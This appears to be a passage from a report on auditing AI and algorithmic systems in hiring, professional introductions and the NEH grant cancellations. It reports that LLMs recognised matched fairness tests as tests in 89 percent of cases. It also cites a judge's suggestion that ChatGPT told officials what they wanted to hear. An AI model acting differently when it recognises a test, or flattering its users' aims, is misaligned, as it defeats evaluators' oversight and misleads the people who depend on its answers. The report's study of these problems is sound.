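where *p* is the selection rate for both groups together and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. Here *p* is 10 percent and *z* is 0.04/0.019, or about 2.1. If the system really selected both groups at the same rate, chance would produce a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5 percent of the time.

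| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 60 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| 6 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 550 of 5,000 | 450 of 5,000 | 0.82 | 3.3 |

The second row has the same ratio as the first, but it is weak evidence because moving a single place from A to B would make the ratio exactly 1. The third row passes the four-fifths rule, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Under the EEOC guidelines, a low ratio based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact, and a smaller difference may count if it is statistically and practically significant.

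Neither figure proves that the system made a mistake. If 120 of the 200 suitable applicants belong to A and 80 to B, a system that chose only suitable people, at random, would also select about 60 and 40. The system can also make errors when the ratio is 1. Suppose it selects 50 people from each group, but only 45 of those in A and 25 of those in B are suitable. It has then given 30 places to unsuitable people, 25 of them in B. To tell these situations apart, the employer has to learn how many suitable people the system rejected in each group, for example by reviewing a random sample of rejected applicants.

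Combining results for different jobs into one figure can hide a disparity. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The software company pymetrics had screened all the applicants using online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which would not usually raise concern.

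The researchers then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below 0.8 and a significant *z*. Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers corrected for this, which left 82 positions, or 10.6 percent of the 772. These positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

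### Two applications that differ in one detail

In a matched test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one signal, such as the applicant's name. If the system consistently treats them differently, the signal must be the reason. The auditor therefore does not need to know whether the groups are equally suitable.

Economists have used such tests on human employers for decades. In one experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about 2 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the design with 14 language models in place of the employers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

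The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94 percent of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the White-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1 percent of all pairs, about the same gap as in the experiment with human employers. Of the 13 models released since then, several showed no clear gap, and the others favoured Black names by up to 3 percentage points. The 2023 model also favoured men, while most later ones favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

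In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which rated, approved or ranked people in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction. To test their method, they also planted artificial disparities in some of the data. The method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so the audit can't rule out slight bias.

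This audit also found a problem with matched tests. When given identical applications side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time, and in 89 percent of cases they described the request, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. An obvious test may be a poor measure of how a model treats real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by mixing applications of different quality and spreading the names evenly across them. In these disguised tests, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference they measured. An employer can remove that advantage by shuffling the list.

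Other audits do find large gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to the request, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Leading models of the time then favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

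The result also depends on what the auditor asks for. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé but recommended paying her less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions salaries that were 1 to 3 percent higher on average. Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". When the wording was the same, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in only some models.

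These results don't show that language models in general favour one group, and they give an employer little reason to rely on somebody else's audit. The employer would need to test the model version, instructions and job descriptions it uses, and each output that affects applicants. The test doesn't have to be large. With a gap and a rate of disagreement like GPT-3.5-turbo's, about 1,000 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. An agent's actions need testing as well as its scores. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a pilot of such a test, reports 34 results, four of which remained significant after statistical correction.

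Matched tests can vary details other than race or gender. For example, an employer that suspects its system underrates people with career breaks can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a two-year gap. These tests can't find errors caused by details nobody thought to vary. They also show only whether a detail affects the system's ratings, so someone still has to decide whether it should matter for the job.

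### Watching for changes

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. The provider may update the model a month later, or the employer may change a criterion, so someone has to keep watching the figures.

Monitoring also helps when a single round is too small to be reliable, and the EEOC guidelines suggest looking at a longer period in that case. If an employer selects 6 of 50 people from one group and 4 of 50 from the other every month, the difference in any one month could easily be chance. After ten months the totals are 60 of 500 and 40 of 500, and a difference that size is much less likely to be chance.

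| Change | Possible explanations | A way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| One group's selection rate falls | New model version, new criterion, different applicants | Run saved applications through the old and new versions |
| Overrides become rarer | Better system, less careful reviewers | Plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them |
| Complaints rise | New fault, easier complaint form | Check whether the complaints share a cause |
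| New recruits do worse | Poorer selection, poorer training or management | Compare recruits who joined the same teams before and after the change |

Recruits' performance is the slowest of these signals, because it may take a year to become clear, and it is known only for the people selected.

The employer should decide beforehand what will trigger a pause, since managers who need to fill jobs will be tempted to explain away a bad figure. Suppose that 500 people from group B apply each month and the system normally selects 10 percent of them. With only chance variation, the rate will stay between about 7.4 and 12.6 percent in 19 months out of 20. If the employer tracks 20 such figures and pauses whenever one leaves that range, it will get about one false alarm a month. A range of 6 to 14 percent would produce one about every year and a half. A sensible rule would be to investigate when a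 figure leaves the narrower range and pause when it leaves the wider one.

A slow decline can stay within both limits. If group B's rate drops from 10 to 8 percent, most months will look normal, but the six-month total will be well outside the range expected by chance. The employer should check running totals as well as monthly figures.

Some faults justify pausing rejections without any statistics. If an agent sends one rejection that nobody authorised, or reads one blank right-to-work field as a "no", it has probably done the same to other applicants. An untested model update is also a good reason to hold rejections until someone tests it.

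### When many employers use the same system

An employer's own audit cannot show whether a shared screening system is also rejecting the same people at other employers. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many employers use one system, after farms that plant a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral concern when the same algorithm, or several algorithms based on the same data, can shut a person out of many opportunities for the same arbitrary reason. They argue that a single arbitrary decision is not normally a moral concern in itself, since people rejected by one employer for a silly reason can apply to others.

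Shared software can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still both end up with worse hires. In their model, the firms take turns in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Firms that both use the algorithm get the same ranking, instead of the independent rankings that two recruiters would produce.

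Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter puts the best one first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. A Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, then gives these averages:

| | First firm's hire | Second firm's hire |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both use recruiters | 62.1 | 62.1 |
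| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.4 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 | 61.8 |

Each of two competing firms gets better hires by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then do worse than when they used recruiters, because under a shared ranking the firm that chooses second always has to take the algorithm's second choice. With independent recruiters, that firm often gets its own first choice.

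The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61 percent of the time instead of 60. The proof shows that a better algorithm can make hiring worse, but it gives no reason to expect this when the algorithm is far better than the recruiters.

Bommasani and colleagues measured repeated rejection directly by following people from one employer to another, which was possible because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identification number. On average, the software rejected 42 percent of applications. If four employers each rejected 42 percent independently, about 3 percent of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all of them. In fact, 10 percent of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, and 4 percent of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. A more careful comparison, using each position's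 own rejection rate, also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. In the Kline experiment with 108 companies, however, the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

Applying more widely would lower an applicant's risk of failing everywhere. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But to get the risk below 0.1 percent, people would have to apply to about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study had no measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct.

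Using models from different providers may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one large test, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. In a simulation, 20 firms hiring for the same job each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent.

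Some of this agreement is desirable, since good judges should agree about who is qualified. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred a rival. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, mainly because the models came to agree about skills and experience. It also made most models less favourable to older candidates, a group whose treatment is at issue in the US case *Mobley v. Workday*. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1 percent of older candidates and 14.5 percent of younger ones.

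*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared algorithms leave more people without work. If every firm ranks the candidates identically, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the second, and so on. Someone the first firm rejects can still get a job, and as many people find work as before, although they may be different people. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it is less reassuring for someone the shared system has ranked last by mistake. If employers judged candidates independently, she would have a fresh chance with each one. The partial lottery that Jain and colleagues propose would give her some of that chance back.

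Only a provider, or a regulator with access to the provider's data, can find such people. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to monitor how widely employers share systems, and suggest that legislators consider requiring providers to give researchers access to their data.

### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has been in force since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

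The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer with 60 selections from one group and 40 from the other could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require an audit by age or disability, a matched test, or any check on whether the tool finds suitable people.

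For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for published audit results. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Many of the ratios are hard to interpret. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Combined data can also hide a disparity in a particular job, as the pymetrics records show. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator.

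In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can change the results. Suppose the known selection rates are 12 percent for group A and 10 percent (50 of 500) for group B, a ratio of 0.83. If another 100 rejected applicants who did not state their group all belonged to B, its rate would fall to 8.3 percent and the ratio to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. If those applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28 percent.

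According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, student researchers checked the websites of 391 employers, 267 of which had jobs open in the city, and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. The employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer whose recruiters nearly always follow the tool can still decide that the recruiters make the decisions and that it has nothing to publish.

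In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in the law's first two years. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

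The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could at least show whether recruiters make the decisions themselves, which a published ratio cannot. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

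## How can bad or missing introductions be noticed and repaired?

An auditor needs a list of applicants to calculate a selection rate, but there is rarely such a list for introductions. Complaints don't reveal the missing introductions either, because when a platform fails to introduce a founder to the right investor, neither of them knows what they missed, whereas a job applicant who hears nothing at least knows that she applied.

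A job applicant has already shown that she wants the job, so only the employer still has to decide, whereas an introduction needs both people to agree. Suppose a founder would accept a meeting with investor A 60 percent of the time, but he would accept one with her only 5 percent of the time. If their decisions are independent, both would agree 3 percent of the time. If she would accept a meeting with investor B 30 percent of the time and he would accept 40 percent of the time, both would agree 12 percent of the time. A platform that considered only her preferences would suggest A, even though a meeting with B is more likely to happen.

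A bad introduction does less harm than a bad hire, but it uses up two people's time and attention. An introductory call often takes 30 minutes to an hour, according to *Much of the value of intro calls comes from making further*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Sending everyone to the same few people

A system that recommends whoever is most likely to respond will repeatedly recommend people who are popular, log in often and readily answer, as *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) explains. This causes congestion, in which a few people get more requests than they can handle and others get hardly any.

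If 100 founders each want one meeting this month and 20 investors each have time for five, every founder could get a meeting. But if the platform sends all the founders to the five most popular investors, 20 to each, those five hold 25 meetings and turn 75 founders away, while the other 15 investors get no introductions.

Suppose the popular investors accept every founder they have time for, and 40 percent of their meetings are useful. The other investors are a poorer fit. They accept 60 percent of requests, and 25 percent of their meetings are useful.

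| Founders sent to each popular investor | Meetings | Useful meetings | Chance of a useful meeting with a popular investor | Chance with another investor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 25 | 10 | 10% | – |
| 13 | 46 | 15 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 70 | 21 | 40% | 15% |

Spreading the founders evenly doubles the number of useful meetings. Even for founders sent to the less popular investors, the chance of a useful meeting rises from 10 to 15 percent. They may still feel cheated, since any one of them who switched to a popular investor would have about a 33 percent chance.

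*MODE* (2026) warns that trying too hard to reduce congestion can leave users dissatisfied with less attractive recommendations. It proposes giving each user the best recommendation available, taking everyone else's recommendations as given. In the example, this leads to the middle row, where no founder would gain by switching but the platform loses six useful meetings. An even spread seems better here, especially if the platform rotates who gets the popular investors.

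Some platforms have tried to reduce congestion. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a paper on high-school admissions in New York City, cites work by Rios and colleagues that raised match rates in two dating markets by changing which profiles users saw. It also cites recommendations by the French public employment service that took congestion into account. *Managing Congestion in Two-Sided Platforms* (2023) found that adding some randomness to the rankings in online room rentals could ease congestion without sending people to rooms that suited them less. These platforms are large and offer many similar choices, so the gains may be smaller for a service that makes a few specialised introductions.

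### A conversation, a search and two people's consent

Boardy is an AI agent that introduces founders, investors, customers and job seekers to one another. A new member tells it by phone or message what she is working on and what help she needs. The first call takes about 30 minutes (Konrad, 2026, *Would You Trust AI To Help Raise Your Round?*). Boardy then searches its network for people who fit, and introduces her to someone only if both agree. It can make the introduction by email and book the meeting.

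The agent may misunderstand what the member needs, or its search may miss the right person. Requiring both people's consent prevents unwanted contact, but if the agent describes someone too generously, they may still agree to a meeting that neither would have wanted had they known more.

Boardy's *Warm intros to investors, customers, talent and jobs* advertises 336,768 introductions and a network of more than 286,000 people. That many people form about 41 billion possible pairs, so Boardy has introduced roughly one pair in 120,000. Most of the remaining pairs have no reason to meet, but no overseer could check them all to find the ones that do.

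The number of introductions is a poor measure of their value. Hemmadi (2025), in *Boardy AI raises US$8M seed round for AI networking tool*, also reported the company's claim that its introductions had helped clients find customers and investment. Schmincke (2025), whose firm, Creandum, had just invested in Boardy, repeated in *Boardy* the company's estimate that it had helped bring about more than $10 million in venture investment. Konrad advises taking the company's boasts with "a healthy dose of salt". Even a verified total would include money that founders would have raised anyway.

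An introducer may also have its own interests. In the podcast *What if your venture partner could talk to a thousand founders*, Boardy's founder Andrew D'Souza describes Boardy as a principal with its own goals, not an agent. Konrad reports on plans for a Boardy fund that would invest in some of the deals that come from its introductions, with D'Souza making the final decisions. Someone should therefore check whether founders the fund has a stake in get better introductions than similar founders it has no stake in.

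Newer services give each side its own agent. At Jack and Jill, an employer who likes a candidate asks its agent, Jill, for an introduction. Jill contacts the candidate's agent, Jack, which describes the job to her and asks whether she is interested. If she is, Jill introduces her to the employer by email. According to Jack and Jill's *Introductions*, the candidate sees a pitch that the employer can edit, but never the internal brief, so she can't point out a wrong criterion in it. The employer is told when a candidate declines, but a candidate whom no employer asks to meet receives no rejection that she could question.

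Standout, a similar service, keeps candidates anonymous until they accept an introduction. On its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Standout claims 10,000 candidates, 60 companies and 100 introductions in one month. On those figures, at least 99 percent of the candidates got no introduction. Many may have been content to wait, but an overseer can't tell from these totals which candidates were overlooked.

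### Do suggested contacts change careers?

People with many contacts may find jobs more easily because of those contacts, or because sociable and ambitious people are good at both making contacts and finding jobs. Years before today's introduction agents, LinkedIn separated these explanations by experimenting with its "People You May Know" suggestions.

In 2015 and 2019 the company randomly varied the suggestions that more than 20 million members saw. Some versions led members to add more people who shared many of their contacts, and others more people who shared few. Because the variation was random, researchers could estimate the causal effect of the new contacts. They looked for members who joined a company where a contact already worked, at least a year after the two had connected.

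The 2022 analysis found that moderately distant contacts helped most. The chance of such a job move rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. New contacts who exchanged few messages with members also led to more job moves than those who exchanged many. Simple correlations in the same data had suggested that close contacts helped more.

This is strong evidence that a platform's suggestions can affect who gets a job. It doesn't show that the suggestions create jobs, since a member who gets a job through a new contact may take it from someone else. Two of the five researchers were current or former LinkedIn employees. Members could ignore the suggestions, so the results apply best to the kind of people who accept them.

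The result about messages is a reason not to judge introductions by how much people write to each other. A platform that learned from message counts would suggest more of the contacts who led to the fewest job moves.

### When the score helps to produce the match

In 2014, the dating site OkCupid demonstrated another reason that messages can mislead. The site calculated a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to questions. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), written by a co-founder of the site, described how OkCupid told pairs with a 30 percent match that their match was 90 percent.

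Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, reports that when users saw the true score of 30 percent, they sent a first message 14.2 percent of the time, and about 10 percent of those messages led to a conversation of at least four messages. When they saw a false score of 90 percent, they sent a first message 16.9 percent of the time, and 17 percent of those messages led to such a conversation. That makes about 29 conversations per 1,000 pairs instead of 14. If OkCupid had used conversations to check its score, the false score would have seemed right about many of these pairs.

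*Does Homogamy Matter* (The Society Pages, 2014) describes how OkCupid then took pairs whose true match was 30, 60 or 90 percent and gave each pair a score chosen at random from the same three. *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (Refinery29, 2014) reports that good matches labelled as bad reached a conversation 16 percent of the time, almost the same as bad matches labelled as good. Pairs did best when the score was both high and true, so the calculation had some value beyond the effect of the label.

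Two people can exchange four messages without liking each other. One user replied to Rudder's post that she had gone on dates with people even though they bored her, because the site rated them above 90 percent and she hoped things would improve.

The false low scores may have done more damage, by discouraging people who would have got on. In Zwillich and Rudder's interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Rudder said that OkCupid afterwards told every user who had sent a message under a false score about it. That would leave out anyone who saw a low score and never wrote. A platform can learn much the same thing without deceiving anyone by hiding the score from some randomly chosen pairs and checking whether those with high hidden scores still do better.

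An introduction agent can have this effect without displaying a number. If it tells two people that they are a perfect fit, they may answer more warmly and talk for longer. The agent could send some pairs a plain description instead and compare what happens later in the two groups.

### Asking what came of it

An overseer needs to know what happened after the introduction:

| Question | When to ask | What the answer can hide |
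|---|---|---|
| Did both people reply? | After a week | Politeness, or faith in the agent's description |
| Did they meet? | After a month | A wasted hour |
| Was it worthwhile for each of them? | After one month and again after a year | The views of people who don't answer |
| Did anything harmful happen? | At any time | Harm that people are afraid to report |

The platform should ask the founder and the investor to rate their meeting separately, because the founder may get good advice while the investor gets nothing. If it records only their average rating, it will keep sending that investor the same kind of founder.

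Clicks are even weaker evidence than replies. Rudder found that women who had used an OkCupid app for blind dates enjoyed the dates more or less regardless of how attractive the man was. The same women were as influenced by looks as everyone else when they reacted to profiles online. A system trained on those reactions would have kept them away from men whose company they might have enjoyed.

Later outcomes are more informative but slow to arrive. The LinkedIn researchers compared industries by counting job applications over three months, because not enough time had passed since the 2019 experiments to measure job moves. An introduction agent's model may change several times a year, so the version that introduced members may no longer be in use by the time they report lasting benefits. The platform therefore needs to record which version made each introduction.

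People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people had meetings, 20 answered the survey, and 15 of those said the meeting was useful, which looks like a success rate of 75 percent. Staff then phone 20 of the 80 who didn't answer, and only four say it was useful. If the other 60 are like them, 16 of the 80 found the meeting useful, and the real rate is (15 + 16)/100, or 31 percent.

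The overseer can't use these questions to find introductions that never happened. To find those, the overseer could list the members who have had no introductions for three months, choose 50 at random, and ask someone who knows their field to search for matches by hand. If that person finds a good match for 15 of them, the agent has probably missed good matches for between 17 and 43 percent of the members on the list. Some of the matches found by hand will be wrong, so the platform should offer the introductions and see how many people accept.

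### What the platform can put right

A missed introduction is often easier to repair than a missed job, because the two people can still meet later. Sometimes it is too late, for example when an investor has already spent the fund's money. An unwanted introduction is harder to undo because nobody can take back a name and email address once they are shared, so people have to consent before they are introduced.

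*The Forwardable Email* describes a human introducer who always checks with the other person before making an introduction, accepting that this is "a little slower". The person who wants the introduction drafts an email for him to forward. An AI agent could do the same. This would let a founder describe herself and correct the agent's account of her before anyone reads it.

The other person's consent should also cover what the agent reveals while asking. Solanasis reads Boardy's terms as allowing Boardy to show a member's public LinkedIn information to possible matches before the member agrees to connect, while keeping contact details private until both agree.

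When a member reports harassment, the platform should block further contact at once and have a person read the report. The block takes no opportunity from anyone else, so it doesn't need to wait for proof. The agent must also not count this as a failed introduction on the member's record, or she may get fewer introductions because she reported it.

Members should be able to see and correct what the agent has recorded or inferred about them. This matters more now that Boardy offers to contact former bosses and colleagues before making an introduction. Armstrong asked the company for comment three times for *AI is transforming job references* and got no answer, so its safeguards and accuracy are unknown. A mistaken reference could keep someone from getting introductions for years without her knowing. After correcting an error, the platform should repeat the searches that the error affected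 and offer a second introduction wherever one still makes sense.

To keep requests from piling up, members could limit the introductions they receive, for example to five a month. Once someone reaches their limit, the agent should suggest another person, because a founder in a long queue may wait months and never get a meeting.

The platform could also explore by reserving some introductions for people who rarely get any. Suppose it reserves 10 of the 70 monthly meetings that an even spread produces in the earlier example, all with less popular investors. If 15 percent of these are useful, compared with 25 percent of the meetings they replace, the platform loses one useful meeting a month but learns about people it would otherwise ignore. Both people must still agree to meet, and the agent shouldn't tell the investor that a founder came from the reserved group, because a discouraging label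 might lower the founder's chances, as OkCupid's low scores did.

Boardy, Jack and Jill, and Standout advertise how they make introductions, but they don't advertise any controlled comparison showing that members do better because of the introductions. Each could run one by delaying a random tenth of its planned introductions for three months and comparing the members who had to wait with those who didn't. The test would miss most of the later benefits, but it would show whether members soon find each other, or someone just as useful, without the agent.

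## What has happened when AI was used to decide who gets or keeps funding?

Introduction platforms and most funders keep most of their records private, but one funding case is unusually well documented because it went to court. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Two officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. The grants were worth over $100 million, and the recipients had won them in a competition.

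The fullest account is by Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, who decided the case.

### How the officials chose the grants

An application to the NEH normally passes through a panel of experts, the agency's staff and a council of 26 private citizens before the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked at the agency for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants, and in those cases the recipients had broken the terms.

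In January 2025 the new president ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with those subjects.

On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office set up that January to cut federal spending. Neither man had ever administered grants or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

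Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "yes" or "no" and give a reason, in under 120 characters. There were 1,162 descriptions, according to an index of the court exhibits by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the organisations that sued (ACLS (2026)). Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications.

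The final lists combined both reviews. According to ACLS, Fox entered "yes" for every grant that staff had flagged as a DEI risk. For the others, he copied in ChatGPT's answer and its reason.

On 1 April the acting chair, Michael McDonald, asked Fox to spare the projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Over the next two days Fox sent most of the cancellation letters, under McDonald's name.

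### How far ChatGPT's answers decided the result

Many of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT answered "yes" for projects to restore Albany's oldest Dutch colonial house, produce an edition of the laws of ancient Rome and digitise old Boston Pops broadcasts. It also answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, but the reason it gave only summarised the project and ended in the tag "#DEI".

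ChatGPT also flagged grants inconsistently. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, found 11 grants in the spreadsheet for heating and air-conditioning equipment, of which ChatGPT had flagged two. One was for a North Carolina museum that wanted to protect its collections. ChatGPT's stated reason for flagging it was that this would help "diverse audiences" see the collections.

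The question made such answers likely, because "at all" sets a very low threshold and almost any humanities project has some connection with culture or identity. McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred which answers the officials wanted and given them. That is speculation, but someone could test it by asking a neutrally worded question about the same descriptions and counting how many answers change.

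But a bad answer from ChatGPT did not always change what happened to a grant, because the officials cancelled nearly everything. About 1,477 grants were on their lists to cancel, and only about 40 from the previous administration survived. The court counted 1,057 that the officials ended because of the DEI label, and Cavanaugh testified that a grant with that label could not be on the list to keep. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

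| | Cancelled | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Marked as DEI | 1,057 | 0 |
| Not marked as DEI | about 420 | about 40 |

No grant labeled "yes" survived, compared with about 9 percent of those labeled "no". If the 1,057 "yes" grants had survived at the same rate as the others, roughly 90 would have been kept. This is a crude estimate, since the two groups of grants differed. It also overstates ChatGPT's effect, because some of the 1,057 labels came from staff ratings, and the court did not separate those from ChatGPT's.

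Most of the damage therefore came from the officials' aim. McDonald testified that the idea was to start with "a clean slate", and Wolfson testified that the search had widened from DEI to anything that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. ChatGPT sped up the process and supplied a written reason for each grant. A list with a "DEI Rationale" beside every project looks as if someone judged each one separately, even if nobody did.

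### Three safeguards that failed

Specialists at the NEH had reviewed the grants first. ACLS (2026) writes in its own account of the case that the ChatGPT list replaced the staff's list, but the court found that officials combined the two. This was worse for the grant holders than using either list alone.

Suppose that 100 grants have a real connection with some criterion and 100 have none. Staff recognise 80 of the first group and wrongly flag 10 of the second. A chatbot recognises 90 and wrongly flags 40. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend heavily on how the funder combines them:

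| A grant is cancelled if | Connected grants flagged | Unconnected grants flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| staff flag it | 80 | 10 |
| the chatbot flags it | 90 | 40 |
| either flags it | 98 | 46 |
| both flag it | 72 | 4 |

Fox used the third rule. An expert could flag a grant but could not clear one that the chatbot had flagged, so adding the experts did not protect grants from the chatbot's false alarms. Under the fourth rule, the same experts would have removed nine out of ten of those false alarms.

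People also took part at every stage, as many AI rules ask. Fox wrote the question and copied the answers, Cavanaugh worked on the lists with him, and McDonald saw the lists before the letters went out. But the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant. Fox went further than the people who deferred to AI in the hiring experiments, because he was looking for grants to cancel and had no wish to find the chatbot wrong.

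McDonald wanted to find mistakes and noticed some, but he did not know that the reasons came from ChatGPT, and he had little time. Fox told him that there was "pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later described as a tactic to hurry him. When shown some of the reasons under oath, McDonald agreed that they made no sense.

In practice, McDonald also lacked the power to act on what he saw, although the law gave it to him. Congress put the chair in charge of the NEH's grants and gave DOGE no role in them, but McDonald wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". The letters went out from an address outside the agency, with a signature McDonald had not typed. In the terms used for AI agents, this was acting without authority, which would have been an error even if every label had been right.

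### The government's defence

The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decision, as he testified. The ACLS index of exhibits gives this some support, since it describes a list of grants to keep as the work of McDonald and Wolfson. But McDonald could not explain why the list included some grants and left out similar ones, and the judge gave more weight to emails written at the time.

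Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". Government lawyers said he had used it only to show how a grant might relate to DEI, and suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from the chatbot. McMahon rejected that argument because the officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox had also defended some of the answers under oath. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in 1873, counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

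The government argued more broadly that an elected administration may set its own priorities and save money. Cavanaugh said he did not regret the lost incomes because cutting the deficit mattered more, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). He also conceded that the deficit had not fallen. The judge accepted that a new administration can prefer different projects in future rounds, but held that it cannot take back grants already awarded because it dislikes the ideas in them.

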